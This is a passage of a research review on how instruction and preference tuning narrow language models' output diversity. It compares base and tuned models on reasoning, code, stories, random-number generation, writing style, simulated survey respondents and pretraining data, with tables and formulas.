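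When a model's correct answers become less diverse, sampling it several times and taking the most common answer improves accuracy less. This kind of voting raised the base model's GSM8K score from 56.0% to 80.4%, but raised the Think model's by only 0.4 points, partly because Think had so few errors to correct. Comparing models of equal accuracy is fairer. On algebra problems, the Think model without reasoning and the RL-Zero model trained on mathematics both solved about 49% at the first attempt, but the RL-Zero model's correct answers were about twice as diverse. Voting raised its score by 15 points, compared with 7 for the Think model.

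### How far the result extends

All 13 checkpoints come from one family and have 7 billion parameters. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference between Think and Instruct to the breadth of the SFT data, and advise developers to use more than one or two teachers (models whose outputs serve as training examples). But the two SFT stages differ in much more than the number of teachers. Instruct's data omit the reasoning and add examples of calling software functions, and its training starts from a model that has already been through SFT once. Isolating the effect of the teachers would require tuning the same base model on two datasets that differ only in their teachers. The researchers list direct tests of data composition as future work.

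Some of the test material also overlaps with the tuning data, and a model that has seen a problem before may well solve it the same way each time. For HumanEval, word sequences that also appear in the SFT data cover 30% of the test text for Instruct and 22% for Think. However, nine of the 15 tasks have 2% overlap or less, and they show the same general pattern. The choice of temperature doesn't explain the losses either. The base model was a little more diverse at its recommended setting of 1.0 than at 0.6, so the comparison at 0.6 slightly understates the gap.

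### Matched pairs from three other families

*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe, August 2026) extends the evidence to other developers' models, though it compares only the base and instruction-tuned versions. It tested Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on multiple-choice questions from three benchmarks. For each question, the model wrote five rationales, which are short arguments for its chosen answer. The study measured how much the five differed from each other as 1 minus Self-BLEU, and also computed Unique-2, which is Distinct-n for two-word sequences.

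The rationales became more alike in all nine model-benchmark pairs. Diversity fell most for Mistral on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, from 0.813 to 0.626. Unique-2 fell in six pairs but rose in three, so a tuned model can evidently use more varied phrases and still write five rationales that overlap more than before.

A tuned model might pick different answers or write longer rationales, and either could distort these scores. Proskurina and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, using only questions where both versions of a model chose the same answer and cutting the rationales to equal length. Variety across rationales still fell in all three families, by 0.036 for Qwen (0.080 without these controls), 0.069 for Mistral (0.088) and 0.012 for Llama (0.041). The controls removed more than half of the apparent loss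 in Qwen and Llama. Unique-2 rose by about 0.05 in Mistral and Llama and barely changed in Qwen.

Tuning also made the models more confident. In every comparison, the probabilities became more concentrated on one answer option, and the models' stated confidence increased. On ARC-Easy, Llama's stated confidence rose from 49% to 90% while its accuracy stayed at 82.2%. The gain in confidence only partly coincided with the loss of diversity. On CommonsenseQA, the share of questions on which a model became both more certain and less varied in its rationales was 55% for Llama, 69% for Qwen and 78% for Mistral. The study measured diversity only in wording, so it does not show whether the arguments also converged.

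### Why studies blame different stages

A study can detect only the diversity lost after the stage it uses as a baseline. Kirk and colleagues started from SFT, so any loss they found had to come later. Results also depend on the state of the model, since a stage can remove only the diversity that earlier stages have left. Someone who studied only the Think lineage would conclude that DPO is nearly harmless, while someone who studied Instruct on news summaries would conclude that DPO is the main cause of the loss.

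The stage at which most diversity is lost also depends on the task. For reasoning, *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning* (Dang, Baek and colleagues, 2025) attributes the loss to SFT. It tracked pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. During SFT, pass@1 improved while pass@k for larger k deteriorated, and later reinforcement learning did not restore it. In story writing, Peeperkorn and colleagues (2025) found the steepest drop at DPO. The relative effects of the stages can vary even on one task. On GSM8K, SFT reduced diversity the most in Think, while in Instruct reinforcement learning reduced it nearly as much as SFT did.

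Studies also differ in which outputs they compare. In *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models*, Guo, Shang and Clavel (2024) took one output from each of many prompts, so they measured how varied a model's writing is in general, not how many answers it gives to one question. Karouzos and colleagues cite that work as finding little effect from SFT, but their own result for Think is very different. Guo and colleagues also differ from Kirk's group on preference tuning, which they think is probably due to the type of task. The two approaches can disagree because a model that gives the same answer each time to any one prompt can still vary a good deal from prompt to prompt.

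Differences in the prompt can also confound comparisons between stages. In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had four successive checkpoints of a larger, 32-billion-parameter OLMo model continue human short stories. They measured, among other things, how unevenly a story moves between topics, lingering on one and then jumping to another. For stories from *The New Yorker*, this unevenness declined gradually, from 8% below the human level in the base model's continuations to 15% below after SFT and 22% below at the end of tuning. However, the base model received only the opening of the story, while the tuned models received it in chat format with an instruction to continue. The change from base to SFT therefore reflects both training and the different prompt, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. The later stages share one format, so comparisons among them avoid this problem.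 The problem arises in any study that prompts base and tuned models differently, and it affects the step from base to SFT, where the Think lineage lost the most diversity.

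## Does tuning remove good answers or only bad ones?

A base model's answers vary partly because many of them are wrong, off topic or incoherent. That kind of variety isn't worth keeping, and much of the narrowing that studies report could come from removing these bad answers.

### Open questions with several good answers

*From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (Lake, Choi and Durrett, 2025) makes a detailed case for this view. Lake and colleagues compared the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model with its tuned chat version. They also tested the base model with URIAL, a prompt whose instructions and three example exchanges lead it to answer like an assistant. The questions came from ConflictingQA, which covers disputed topics, and LIMA-OE, which consists of forum questions with many valid answers, such as requests for advice.

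Each model answered each question five times at temperature 0.5. The researchers measured how alike two answers were by reducing each to its set of distinct word stems and computing the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of stems the two sets share divided by the number that occur in either. GPT-4 rated helpfulness from 1 to 5.

| Model | ConflictingQA: helpfulness | ConflictingQA: similarity | LIMA-OE: helpfulness | LIMA-OE: similarity |
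|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 2.21 | 0.17 | 3.08 | 0.11 |
| Base with URIAL | 4.00 | 0.23 | 4.34 | 0.24 |
| Chat | 4.78 | 0.36 | 4.94 | 0.34 |

The chat model's answers were better and more alike. If tuning had suppressed useful material, some helpful answers from the base model should have contained things that the chat model left out. Lake and colleagues looked for such answers by comparing base answers with a chat answer to the same question. They measured vocabulary overlap and had GPT-4 rate how fully the chat answer covered each base answer's content. Base answers with a lot of content missing from the chat answer were mostly unhelpful, and the helpful ones mostly repeated what the chat answer contained. The researchers concluded that tuning loses little useful information.

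Lake and colleagues also found that the chat model combines in one answer what the base model spreads over several. On ConflictingQA, most of the base model's answers supported either yes or no, while the chat model far more often presented both sides, and did so more consistently from one attempt to the next. They describe this as a shift towards Overton pluralism, a term from *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024). A set of answers is Overton-pluralistic if it contains every reasonable answer to the question, and a single answer can qualify by combining them all.

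A balanced overview clearly helps a person who reads only one answer. It is less useful to someone building a dataset of opinion pieces, because 500 balanced overviews can't replace 250 arguments on each side, even if the overviews contain all the same points.

The evidence on lost information is also weaker than the conclusion suggests. Measuring vocabulary overlap partly produces the result by itself, because the chat model's answers on ConflictingQA were about eleven times as long as the base model's. If every word of a short answer recurs in one with eleven times as many distinct words, the Jaccard similarity is still only 1/11, or 9%. Short answers therefore seem to contain a lot that the longer answers leave out, and they are probably rated less helpful too. GPT-4's coverage ratings avoid this problem, but five attempts per question are too few to reveal rare answers. A good answer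 that the base model gives once in fifty attempts has about a 10% chance of appearing among five. Lake and colleagues note that they tested only two English datasets and models of up to 7 billion parameters.

In their second experiment, they tested whether prompting alone could make a base model answer like a tuned one. The most successful prompts included example answers from the chat model and a summary of its answer to the same question. On LIMA-OE, the base model's answers then reached a similarity of 0.33 to the chat model's, close to the 0.34 between the chat model's own answers. On ConflictingQA, the figures were 0.31 and 0.36. This comparison favors the base model, since it uses the closest of five base answers but an average for the chat model, and the summary gave away much of the content. Still, it is fair evidence that tuned answers lie within the base model's range. It doesn't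 show that the base model's other good answers lie within the tuned model's range, which the quality-control argument depends on.

A comparison with human views would be a more direct test. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes two scores, counterparts of recall and precision, where O<sub>H</sub> is the set of viewpoints that people support or regard as defensible and O<sub>M</sub> is the set that the model generates:

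$$\text{Coverage} = \frac{|O_M \cap O_H|}{|O_H|}, \qquad \text{Validity} = \frac{|O_M \cap O_H|}{|O_M|}$$

Suppose people hold four defensible positions on a question. A base model that gives ten positions, including all four, has a coverage of 1 and a validity of 0.4. A tuned model that gives three of the four and nothing else has a coverage of 0.75 and a validity of 1. Tuning has removed six bad positions and one good one, but a diversity score alone would not show how many of each were lost.

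### Counting only the valid outputs

In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) count only valid outputs when they measure diversity. Their metric, effective semantic diversity, is the number of different valid outputs divided by the number of attempts, so errors and duplicates don't raise the score.

They applied it first to computer programs, which they could check by running. They rewrote 108 competition problems so that each described only the inputs to a function and left the model to decide what the function should do. Each model wrote 32 programs per problem. A program was valid if it ran without errors and returned a value on every test input. Two programs counted as the same if they gave identical outputs on all the tests, even if their code differed.

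By this measure, tuned models scored higher than their base models, and preference-tuned models led by an average of 1.29 standard deviations. Models trained with reinforcement learning also scored much higher than their SFT versions, but DPO's advantage over SFT was too small to be statistically reliable. Among the valid programs alone, however, the preference-tuned models produced more duplicates than the SFT models did. Preference tuning made the valid programs less varied, but it made so many more programs valid that the total number of different valid ones rose.

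This standard is low, since a function that returns 7 for every input counts as valid and one that returns 8 counts as a different program. The result therefore shows that tuned models write more programs that run and behave differently, but it doesn't show that those programs contain more useful ideas.

In this study, preference tuning reduced the variety of vocabulary and syntax in programs even where it did not reduce the variety of their behaviour. *Is Functional Correctness Enough to Evaluate Code Language Models?* (2024) found that instruction-tuned models' programs were on average 26% more similar than those of their base models, partly because the tuned models reused the same function and variable names. Similar wording is harmless to someone who only wants to run the code, but embeddings may not distinguish it from similar behaviour. Shypula, Li and colleagues found in *Does Instruction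 Tuning Reduce Diversity?* that embedding-based scores correlated poorly with differences in what programs do.

For stories, Shypula and colleagues used 100 prompts and had GPT-4.1 mini judge both quality and similarity. The score for a pair of stories is the product of their two quality ratings and their dissimilarity. These are the average scores for Llama 3.1 and the Tülu 3 models built on it, on a scale of 0 to 100, when the prompt contained no examples:

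| Model | Quality | Variety, ignoring quality | Variety, weighted by quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B base | 32.2 | 69.7 | 9.9 |
| 8B after SFT | 58.6 | 60.2 | 19.8 |
| 8B after DPO | 88.8 | 30.7 | 18.1 |
| 8B after reinforcement learning | 90.7 | 24.8 | 19.0 |
| 70B base | 56.1 | 59.9 | 18.0 |
| 70B after SFT | 68.3 | 56.8 | 22.8 |
| 70B after DPO | 90.2 | 24.9 | 17.9 |
| 70B after reinforcement learning | 92.0 | 21.2 | 16.0 |

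The small base model wrote such poor stories that tuning doubled its quality-weighted variety. The large base model wrote better stories, and it ended tuning with less quality-weighted variety than it started with. At both sizes, this measure was highest after SFT.

The raw scores do not support the paper's summary, which reports a large and significant advantage for preference tuning over SFT in stories. The preference-tuned model scores higher in only 10 of the 21 matched pairs of models and prompt formats, and the Llama 3.1 Instruct models score below their base models in all six comparisons. The paper's result for programs may well be sound.

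### Uncertainty in longer texts

Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, defend tuned models on different grounds. They argue that earlier comparisons neglected length, since tuned models usually write more. Their measure, canopy entropy, adds up the model's uncertainty at every step of a text, including its uncertainty about when to stop:

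$$CE^{*} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{N} H(Z_t \mid G_t, X)\Big]$$

Here X is the prompt, G<sub>t</sub> is the text so far, Z<sub>t</sub> is the next token or the end of the text, N is the length, and H is the Shannon entropy. They also report the branching factor, which is roughly the effective number of options for the next token.

They tested base and tuned versions of Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B on mathematics, code, sentence completion and stories, with 100 texts for each of 100 prompts per task. Tuning lowered the branching factor in all 12 comparisons, and by 42% to 82% in 11 of them. Canopy entropy fell in ten of the 12. It rose by 29% for Gemma's stories and by 2% for Qwen's, though Qwen's rise is within the margin of error.

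Tuning cut the branching factor for Gemma's stories from 8.7 to 2.2, but the tuned model's stories were long enough that their total entropy rose. Many small choices of wording can add up to high entropy without making the stories differ in ways a reader would care about.

Two of the findings favour tuning. In the base models, longer texts usually had less uncertainty per token, a sign that they were becoming repetitive. Tuning weakened or reversed this pattern in 11 of the 12 comparisons. Uncertainty per token also predicted semantic diversity, measured by cosine distance, better after tuning. In a regression that controlled for length and task, a one-standard-deviation rise in uncertainty per token increased the log-odds of the diversity score by 0.688 in base models and 2.011 in tuned models. Cheng and colleagues conclude that tuned models turn uncertainty into differences of meaning more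 efficiently than base models do.

Greater efficiency doesn't mean greater diversity, because tuned models have less uncertainty to turn into anything. Leaving aside the terms for length, the regression gives the difference between tuned and base models as

$$-0.325 + 1.323R$$

where R is the uncertainty per token in standard deviations from the average. A tuned model is therefore less diverse than a base model with the same uncertainty unless R exceeds about 0.25, and the fall in branching factors implies that most tuned models lie below that. The study doesn't measure quality or factual accuracy either, so it can't show whether the lost variety was worth having.

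### More claims than before, but fewer than a web search

Variety in factual claims is easier to interpret than variety in wording. In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) gave 27 models released between late 2022 and 2025 200 differently worded requests about each of 155 topics. They used a language model to split the 1.7 million responses into 70 million claims, and a classifier to group claims that implied one another. They then trimmed the samples so that each covered a similar share of what its model might produce, and computed the effective number of different claims.

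The number of different claims rose over the three years in every model family except Qwen. GPT-5 averaged the most, at 2,621 per topic. Up to 40 web pages, found by searching for the topic's name, yielded 3,110, or 18.7% more. The true gap is probably larger because the trimming favoured the models. Models made more varied claims when given passages from web pages. Larger models made less varied claims than smaller ones.

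These results count against the idea that tuned models are bound to become narrower with each generation. They can't show what tuning removes, because Wright and colleagues tested no base models. The researchers also didn't check whether the claims were true, so invented facts would raise a model's score, and errors on web pages would raise the search baseline. But on topics from five of eight countries, the models' claims reflected English Wikipedia significantly more than Wikipedia in the local language, a gap that errors don't explain.

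### One answer or a thousand

How much the loss of diversity matters depends on what the text is for. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (2025) divides tasks into eight categories by which differences between answers would matter to a user. In some of these categories, we should expect uniform answers.

Someone who needs only one answer loses nothing when a model stops giving other answers, as long as the one it settles on is right, but sometimes it is wrong. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite misconceptions, Karouzos and colleagues found that the most common of 16 answers was correct less often than a single answer, because the models had converged on the misconception.

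Karouzos and colleagues found that tuning also reduced the variety among valid outputs, to a degree that depended on the task. This matters to anyone who needs a thousand different valid texts. Comparisons with people also suggest that good answers are missing. *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 leading models for outputs that were both distinct and of high quality, and found significantly less diversity than among human writers.

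A made-up example shows how the two needs can favour different generators. Generator D behaves like a base model. Half its texts are faulty, and the valid half are spread evenly over 1,000 kinds. Generator E behaves like a tuned model. It makes no errors, but it can write only 60 kinds of text, all equally often. If a generator writes n texts, of which a share v are valid and spread evenly over k kinds, the expected number of different valid kinds is

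$$k\Big(1 - \Big(1 - \frac{v}{k}\Big)^{n}\Big)$$

| Texts written | Different valid kinds from D | Different valid kinds from E |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 10 | 5 | 9 |
| 100 | 49 | 49 |
| 1,000 | 394 | 60 |
| 10,000 | 993 | 60 |

At 100 texts, the two generators do equally well, although D has made about 50 errors and E none. E is better for anyone who wants fewer texts, but it is of little use for many more because it produces nothing new after its first few hundred.

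A test with few samples can therefore give the narrower generator a higher score. With the 32 attempts per prompt that Shypula and colleagues used, effective semantic diversity would be 0.78 for E and 0.50 for D. Their finding that tuned models produce more distinct valid programs may hold at 32 attempts but not at 10,000.

D's advantage also depends on whether its errors can be found. A program can run code and discard whatever fails, so removing D's faulty half takes only computing time. Film reviews have no such test, so someone would have to read all 10,000 to remove the 5,000 bad ones, or accept a dataset that is half faulty.

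## How far does generated text depart from the human text it should resemble?

A generator can write many different valid texts and still produce them in the wrong proportions. Detecting this requires comparing its output with the distribution it should match, which nobody knows exactly for most kinds of writing. A few simple tasks are exceptions because we can calculate the right proportions mathematically.

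### Random numbers and games

West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, asked models for a random integer from 0 to 10, so each number should come up one time in eleven. They tested Llama 3.1 base models with 8 and 70 billion parameters and four tuned versions of each: Meta's Instruct model and the Tülu 3 models after SFT, after DPO and after the full recipe, which ends with reinforcement learning. Each model gave 1,500 valid answers.

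The base models came much closer to uniform than the tuned ones, though no model was perfectly uniform. The tuned models gave 7 far more often than any other number, and Llama Instruct gave it most of the time. The chi-squared statistic, which measures how far the observed counts are from equal counts, was roughly ten or more times as high for the tuned models as for the base models. The 70-billion-parameter models were further from uniform than the smaller ones.

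To test whether the tuned models merely lacked randomness, West and Potts raised the temperature of the smaller ones until their next-token distributions had at least as much entropy as the base model's. The tuned models' answers were still less uniform than the base model's. The added randomness seems to have gone largely to tokens that are not valid answers rather than to the numbers the models rarely produced.

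When the prompt asked for ten random numbers in a row, the tuned models' totals for each number looked much better. At 70 billion parameters, three of the four tuned versions used the eleven numbers more evenly than the base model did. But the tuned models also avoided repeating numbers. Ten truly random draws from eleven numbers most often contain three repeats, and contain none only about once in 650 attempts. The base models' sequences also had three repeats most often, while every tuned model's sequences most often had none. Someone who checked only how often each number occurred would miss this and rate three of the 70-billion-parameter tuned models above the base model.

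In some games, predictable players do worse. West and Potts had the models play two such games against a program that could read their move probabilities. In rock paper scissors, the program always countered the model's most likely move. In hide and seek, the model chose a hiding place and the program searched the place the model was most likely to choose. The table gives the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost.

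| Player | Rock paper scissors, 8B | Rock paper scissors, 70B | Hide and seek, 8B | Hide and seek, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random play | 0 | 0 | 71.4 | 71.4 |
| Llama 3.1 base | −21.6 | −15.0 | 33.8 | 51.0 |
| Tülu 3 after SFT | −25.4 | −21.3 | −18.2 | 6.2 |
| Tülu 3 after DPO | −34.9 | −34.0 | −50.0 | −30.2 |
| Tülu 3, full recipe | −40.1 | −33.6 | −55.2 | −33.6 |
| Llama Instruct | −36.9 | −50.1 | −13.0 | −38.0 |

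The base model did best in every column. In rock paper scissors, the tuned models were also more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss, which was not consistently true of the base models. The prompts for base and tuned models differed slightly in wording, because base models often need a task framed as text to continue. This difference in wording is unlikely to explain the 89-point gap between the large base model and Llama Instruct in hide and seek.

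West and Potts also had people judge contests between four-line poems by three of the 70-billion-parameter models. On all four topics, the base model wrote the poem judged most original, but never the one judged most pleasant. The judges' overall preferences correlated with pleasantness (0.34) and hardly at all with originality (−0.08), which suggests one reason why training on preferences might favour conventional verse. But only the best of each model's five poems counts in a contest, which favours models whose poems vary more in quality. The contests also included no human poems, so they don't measure conformity.

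### Style and syntax

For ordinary prose, researchers have to estimate the target from a sample of human writing. One way is to describe each text by its grammar. In 1988 the linguist Douglas Biber counted 67 features of English texts, such as past-tense verbs and second-person pronouns, and found that they tend to vary together along six dimensions. The first runs from involved language, as in conversation, to informational language, as in official documents. A text's position on these dimensions depends on its register, the variety of language that suits a situation.

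*Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (Milička, Marklová and Cvrček, 2025) used these dimensions to compare 16 models with a corpus of contemporary British English. Each model continued a text from its first 500 words, and the researchers compared the result with the human author's own continuation. They scaled the average difference on each dimension by how much the two parts of a human text differ, and combined the six results into one score.

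The base version of Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, came closest to the human texts. Its average shift was about as large as the shift between the first and second parts of the originals. An older base model, OpenAI's davinci-002, also did well, especially on the dimension that measures how explicitly a text identifies what it refers to, where most other models did badly. The models mostly shifted towards more informational, more explicit and less abstract prose, and temperature made no systematic difference. The tuned version of Llama 3.1 failed completely on some texts, and its outputs for them had nearly identical scores on two dimensions, although the originals differed.

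The test favours base models because continuing a text is what pretraining teaches, while the tuned models needed an instruction, which also asked for at least 5,000 words. Prompts can have a large effect on style. When Milička and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the long system prompt used in ChatGPT, its style was closer to that of newer OpenAI models than to its own style under the short instruction. The result for base models also covers only English, because no base model worked properly in Czech. The best score in Czech, from Claude 3 Opus, was about as bad as the worst scores in English.

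The benchmark also compares only averages, so it can't reveal a loss of variety. In *Domain Regeneration*, Ju, Blix and Williams (2025) looked at the spread as well. They gave tuned Llama and Mistral models the opening of a Wikipedia article (256 words) or a news article (180 words) and had them write the rest. For a third source, the forum "Explain Like I'm 5" (ELI5), they gave the models only the question. The table shows the school grade needed to read the articles, according to the Flesch-Kincaid formula, which uses word and sentence length.

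| Texts | Mean grade | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| News, human | 12.6 | 8.2 |
| News, Llama 2 70B | 12.7 | 2.1 |
| News, Llama 3.3 70B | 13.8 | 3.2 |
| Wikipedia, human | 10.8 | 2.7 |
| Wikipedia, Llama 2 70B | 12.4 | 2.1 |

Llama 2's news articles have almost the same average reading difficulty as human-written ones, but only a quarter of the spread. This comparison probably exaggerates the loss of diversity. Ju and colleagues computed readability on uncleaned text, so stray lists and fragments may have inflated the spread in the human articles. The generated articles were also longer, and averages over longer texts vary less.

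The study's other measures avoid both problems because they apply to single sentences in cleaned text. They include the depth of a sentence's grammatical tree and the number of different kinds of phrase it contains. With readability, the study compares Llama's output with human text on five measures for each of the three sources. Llama's output varied less in 14 of these 15 comparisons. In 12 of them, the human distribution had a long tail of unusually complex texts or sentences, and in nine of those the tail was shorter in Llama's output.

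The averages often moved too, in directions that depended on the kind of text. The generated Wikipedia and news articles were usually even more complex than the fairly complex originals, while the generated ELI5 answers were as simple as the originals or simpler on several measures. The models evidently distinguish the three kinds of text but tend to exaggerate what is typical of each. Reading some of the output by hand, Ju and colleagues also found features that the originals lacked. The generated Wikipedia articles included value judgements and essay-like endings, one of which praised the letter A as "important and versatile". The generated news stories included extra quotations attributed to famous people, including Warren Buffett.

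In both of these studies the models usually had some human text to imitate. Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026), in *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?*, instead described the situation, for example a creative writing forum and the story idea that a user had posted there. They tested seven tuned models on conversation, academic writing, how-to instructions, stories and news, and represented each text by Biber's 67 features. To compare whole distributions, they used the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

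$$MMD^2 = \bar{k}_{hh} + \bar{k}_{mm} - 2\,\bar{k}_{hm}$$

Each term is the average similarity between the features of two texts, taken over pairs of human texts (hh), pairs of model texts (mm) or mixed pairs (hm). If both sets come from the same distribution, mixed pairs are on average as similar as the others, and the result is close to zero. The measure also responds when the features vary more or less among model texts than among human texts, which a comparison of averages would not show.

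Nieth and colleagues compared random samples of 600 human texts with each other and found that the squared discrepancy almost never exceeded about 0.0025. The discrepancy between model and human texts was above that level for every model in every register. Adding up to three human examples to the prompt usually helped only a little. Larger models were not reliably closer to the human texts, and the ranking changed with the register. Qwen models came closest in conversation, stories and news, and Apertus 70B came closest in academic writing and instructions. Some differences from human text were nearly universal, such as longer words, more nouns made from verbs or adjectives, and fewer past-tense verbs.

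In four of the five registers, the models' texts mostly varied less than the human texts. In conversation they varied more, but they were many times further from the human texts than two human samples are from each other. For example, all the models' conversations were less involved than those of real speakers. The models' conversations are a real counterpart to the made-up generator B, which was also more diverse than its target.

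Nieth and colleagues tested no base models, so they only hypothesize that instruction tuning affects how closely generated text resembles human text. They note that Apertus, tuned on about 4 million examples, was closer to human text than Llama 3.3, tuned on over 10 million, in every register except conversation. But the two models also differ in their pretraining data and in many other ways.

### Simulated people

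Social scientists have proposed using language models in place of survey respondents. The simulated answers would need to differ between people as real answers do, while staying fairly consistent for each person. Suppose one person always links the word "optimism" with yellow and another always links it with blue. If every simulated person instead picks yellow or blue at random each time, the answers as a whole look just as mixed, but the simulated people don't hold different views.

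Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, separated these two kinds of variation. They simulated 150 people with each model and asked each one twice for the colour it associated with each of 199 words. For every word, they compared the difference between a person's own two answers with the difference between that person's answers and other people's:

$$d = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \frac{|\Delta E_{\text{within}}(s) - \Delta E_{\text{between}}(s)|}{\sqrt{2}}$$

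S is the set of simulated people, and ΔE is the perceived difference between two colours. The score is high when people are consistent with themselves and different from each other. Human participants in an earlier experiment averaged 15.82, and no model came near that. The comparison is slightly inexact because the human participants clicked on one of 88 colours, while the models wrote colour codes.

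In a second task, the simulated people judged which of two animals or politicians was more similar to a third. A statistical model then estimated the probability that the population held more than one concept of each animal or politician. For human participants, this probability averaged 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for politicians. For most language models it was lower in both cases, and it was generally no higher for politicians than for animals. The simulated people still disagreed with one another at least as often as real people do, so most of their disagreement was noise rather than a consistent difference between groups.

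Murthy and colleagues tried to make the simulated populations more varied by raising the temperature and by giving each simulated person a persona with an age, a home town and an occupation. Both had small effects. Putting unrelated or scrambled sentences before the question added more variety than the personas did, so the variety the personas added evidently had little to do with differences between people.

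The study also compared models before and after preference tuning. Tuning lowered the colour score by 0.495 on average, and the probability of more than one concept by 0.079. The drop in colour score is small compared with the human score of 15.82, so preference tuning explains little of the gap in colour associations. The comparison cannot show the effect of earlier instruction tuning, because nearly all the "non-aligned" models had already been through some form of it. The one base model, Llama 2, gave so many invalid answers that the researchers left it out.

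### Different models, similar texts

Combining several models may not repair a narrow population, because the work on the "Artificial Hivemind" and the later multilingual study both found that different models also tend to give similar answers. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) similarly finds that judgements of what matters in a text are largely consistent across models but match human readers' judgements only weakly. It warns that simulating a population with several models doesn't amount to sampling several populations. It also points out that the human baseline is easy to get wrong. For instance, one earlier study compared a single model's consistency over two runs with the agreement between two different people.

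In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026) took 44 story ideas from the Reddit forum r/WritingPrompts, with two human stories for each, and had ten models write two stories on the same ideas. A judge then saw a reference story and two candidates, all on one idea, and decided which candidate's plot was closer to the reference's. Because all three stories answer the same prompt, a shared topic can't explain the result. That possibility was the main objection to the original Hivemind comparison.

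Human judges did this for 100 sets of three stories. When one model wrote the reference and the candidates were by a different model and a person, the judges chose the model's story 91% of the time. For the full comparison of 53,240 sets, GPT-5 broke each story down into its themes, actions and outcomes, and the researchers compared embeddings of these descriptions. The automatic choices agreed with the human judges' choices 82% of the time.

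In sets where one candidate came from the same model as the reference, the method chose that candidate between 80% and 90% of the time for most models. The lowest figure was 63%, for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 after SFT. For human references, it chose the other human story only 31% of the time. This difference arises partly because each model counts as one author while the human stories come from many. But that can't explain the results across models. When a reference came from a model, the method chose a human candidate over a story from any of the models only 9% to 17% of the time.

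The 31% figure means that a typical human story was closer to a model's story than to another person's. This would follow if the models write near the centre of the human range. Suppose human stories scatter independently around a centre with variance σ². The expected squared distance is 2σ² between two human stories, but only σ² between a human story and one exactly at the centre. A model can therefore match each human story better than another person would and still reproduce none of the variety among them.

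Thennal D K and Hatzel see this pattern mainly in the strongest models. In a separate comparison, they used GPT-5 as the judge and kept only its most confident choices. The other human story won 6.8% of the time against candidates from a group of frontier models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, 21.6% against mid-sized open models, and 50% against the small OLMo models. Their explanation is that the small models' plots are so unlike human ones that a human reference is equally far from both candidates. Individual plots can thus become more human-like while the set remains just as uniform. As in several other studies, the researchers dropped the base model because it couldn't write coherent stories, so these results don't show how much of the similarity comes from tuning.

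### How much of the gap precedes tuning?

Pretraining could also leave a model's output less diverse than the text it learned from. Wu and Farnia (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?*, tested this with OLMo, Pythia and GPT-Neo, three families of base models whose training text is public. They gave each model the first few tokens of a passage and compared its continuation with the real one.

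They wanted to measure conditional entropy, which is the uncertainty that remains about a continuation once the prefix is known. A corpus usually contains only one continuation of a given prefix, so they could not calculate this for each prefix separately. Instead, they used the conditional Vendi score, an extension of the Vendi score to pairs that Jalali and colleagues had introduced. They multiplied a table of similarities between prefixes by a table of similarities between continuations, entry by entry, and subtracted the entropy due to the prefixes alone:

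$$\exp\Big(H\big(\tfrac{1}{n}K_{XY}\big) - H\big(\tfrac{1}{n}K_X\big)\Big)$$

K<sub>X</sub> is the table for prefixes, K<sub>XY</sub> is the combined table, and H is the entropy of a table's eigenvalues, as in the Vendi score. The result is an effective number of different continuations, after accounting for differences between the prefixes. The table below gives this number for 20,000 prefixes of three to five tokens, with continuations of two to four tokens.

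| Source of the continuations | OLMo | Pythia | GPT-Neo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training text | 338.6 | 262.6 | 260.0 |
| Model, sampling from the full distribution | 297.3 | 241.8 | 238.5 |
| Model, nucleus sampling | 287.3 | 232.2 | 229.6 |
| Model, always the likeliest token | 218.9 | 176.4 | 179.4 |

The models fell short of the training text under every method. Much of the shortfall came from how tokens were chosen, since always taking the most likely token lowered the number by about a third. Even with sampling from the full distribution, the shortfall was 12% for OLMo and 8% for the other two models. The main tests used models with about a billion parameters, but Wu and Farnia also found a substantial gap in models of up to 7 billion.

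This does not mean that base models are too sure of the next word. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) measured the average entropy of next-token predictions on real text for OLMo 2 and Pythia, and found that by the end of pretraining it equals the average cross-entropy. Cross-entropy is the quantity that pretraining minimises, and it has two parts:

$$-\sum_x P(x)\log Q(x) = H(P) + KL(P\,|\,Q)$$

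A model's cross-entropy on real text is the entropy of that text, H(P), plus a KL divergence, which is never negative. If the model's own entropy equals its cross-entropy, it is at least as large as H(P). On average, then, these base models are slightly less certain about the next token than a perfect model would be.

The two findings can both be true, because a model might spread its probability over many continuations that mean much the same. That would give high token entropy but a low score on an embedding-based measure. The very short prefixes could also matter, since the entropy study averaged over ordinary running text. With 32-token prefixes and 16-token continuations, Wu and Farnia found a shortfall under full sampling of at most 2% in all three families. With 8-token prefixes and 64-token continuations, it was between 6% and 11%. These percentages are only a rough guide, because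 the effective number for the training text rises with longer prefixes, when it should fall as more context reduces uncertainty. Still, the gap before tuning seems real but modest, and its size depends on the measure.

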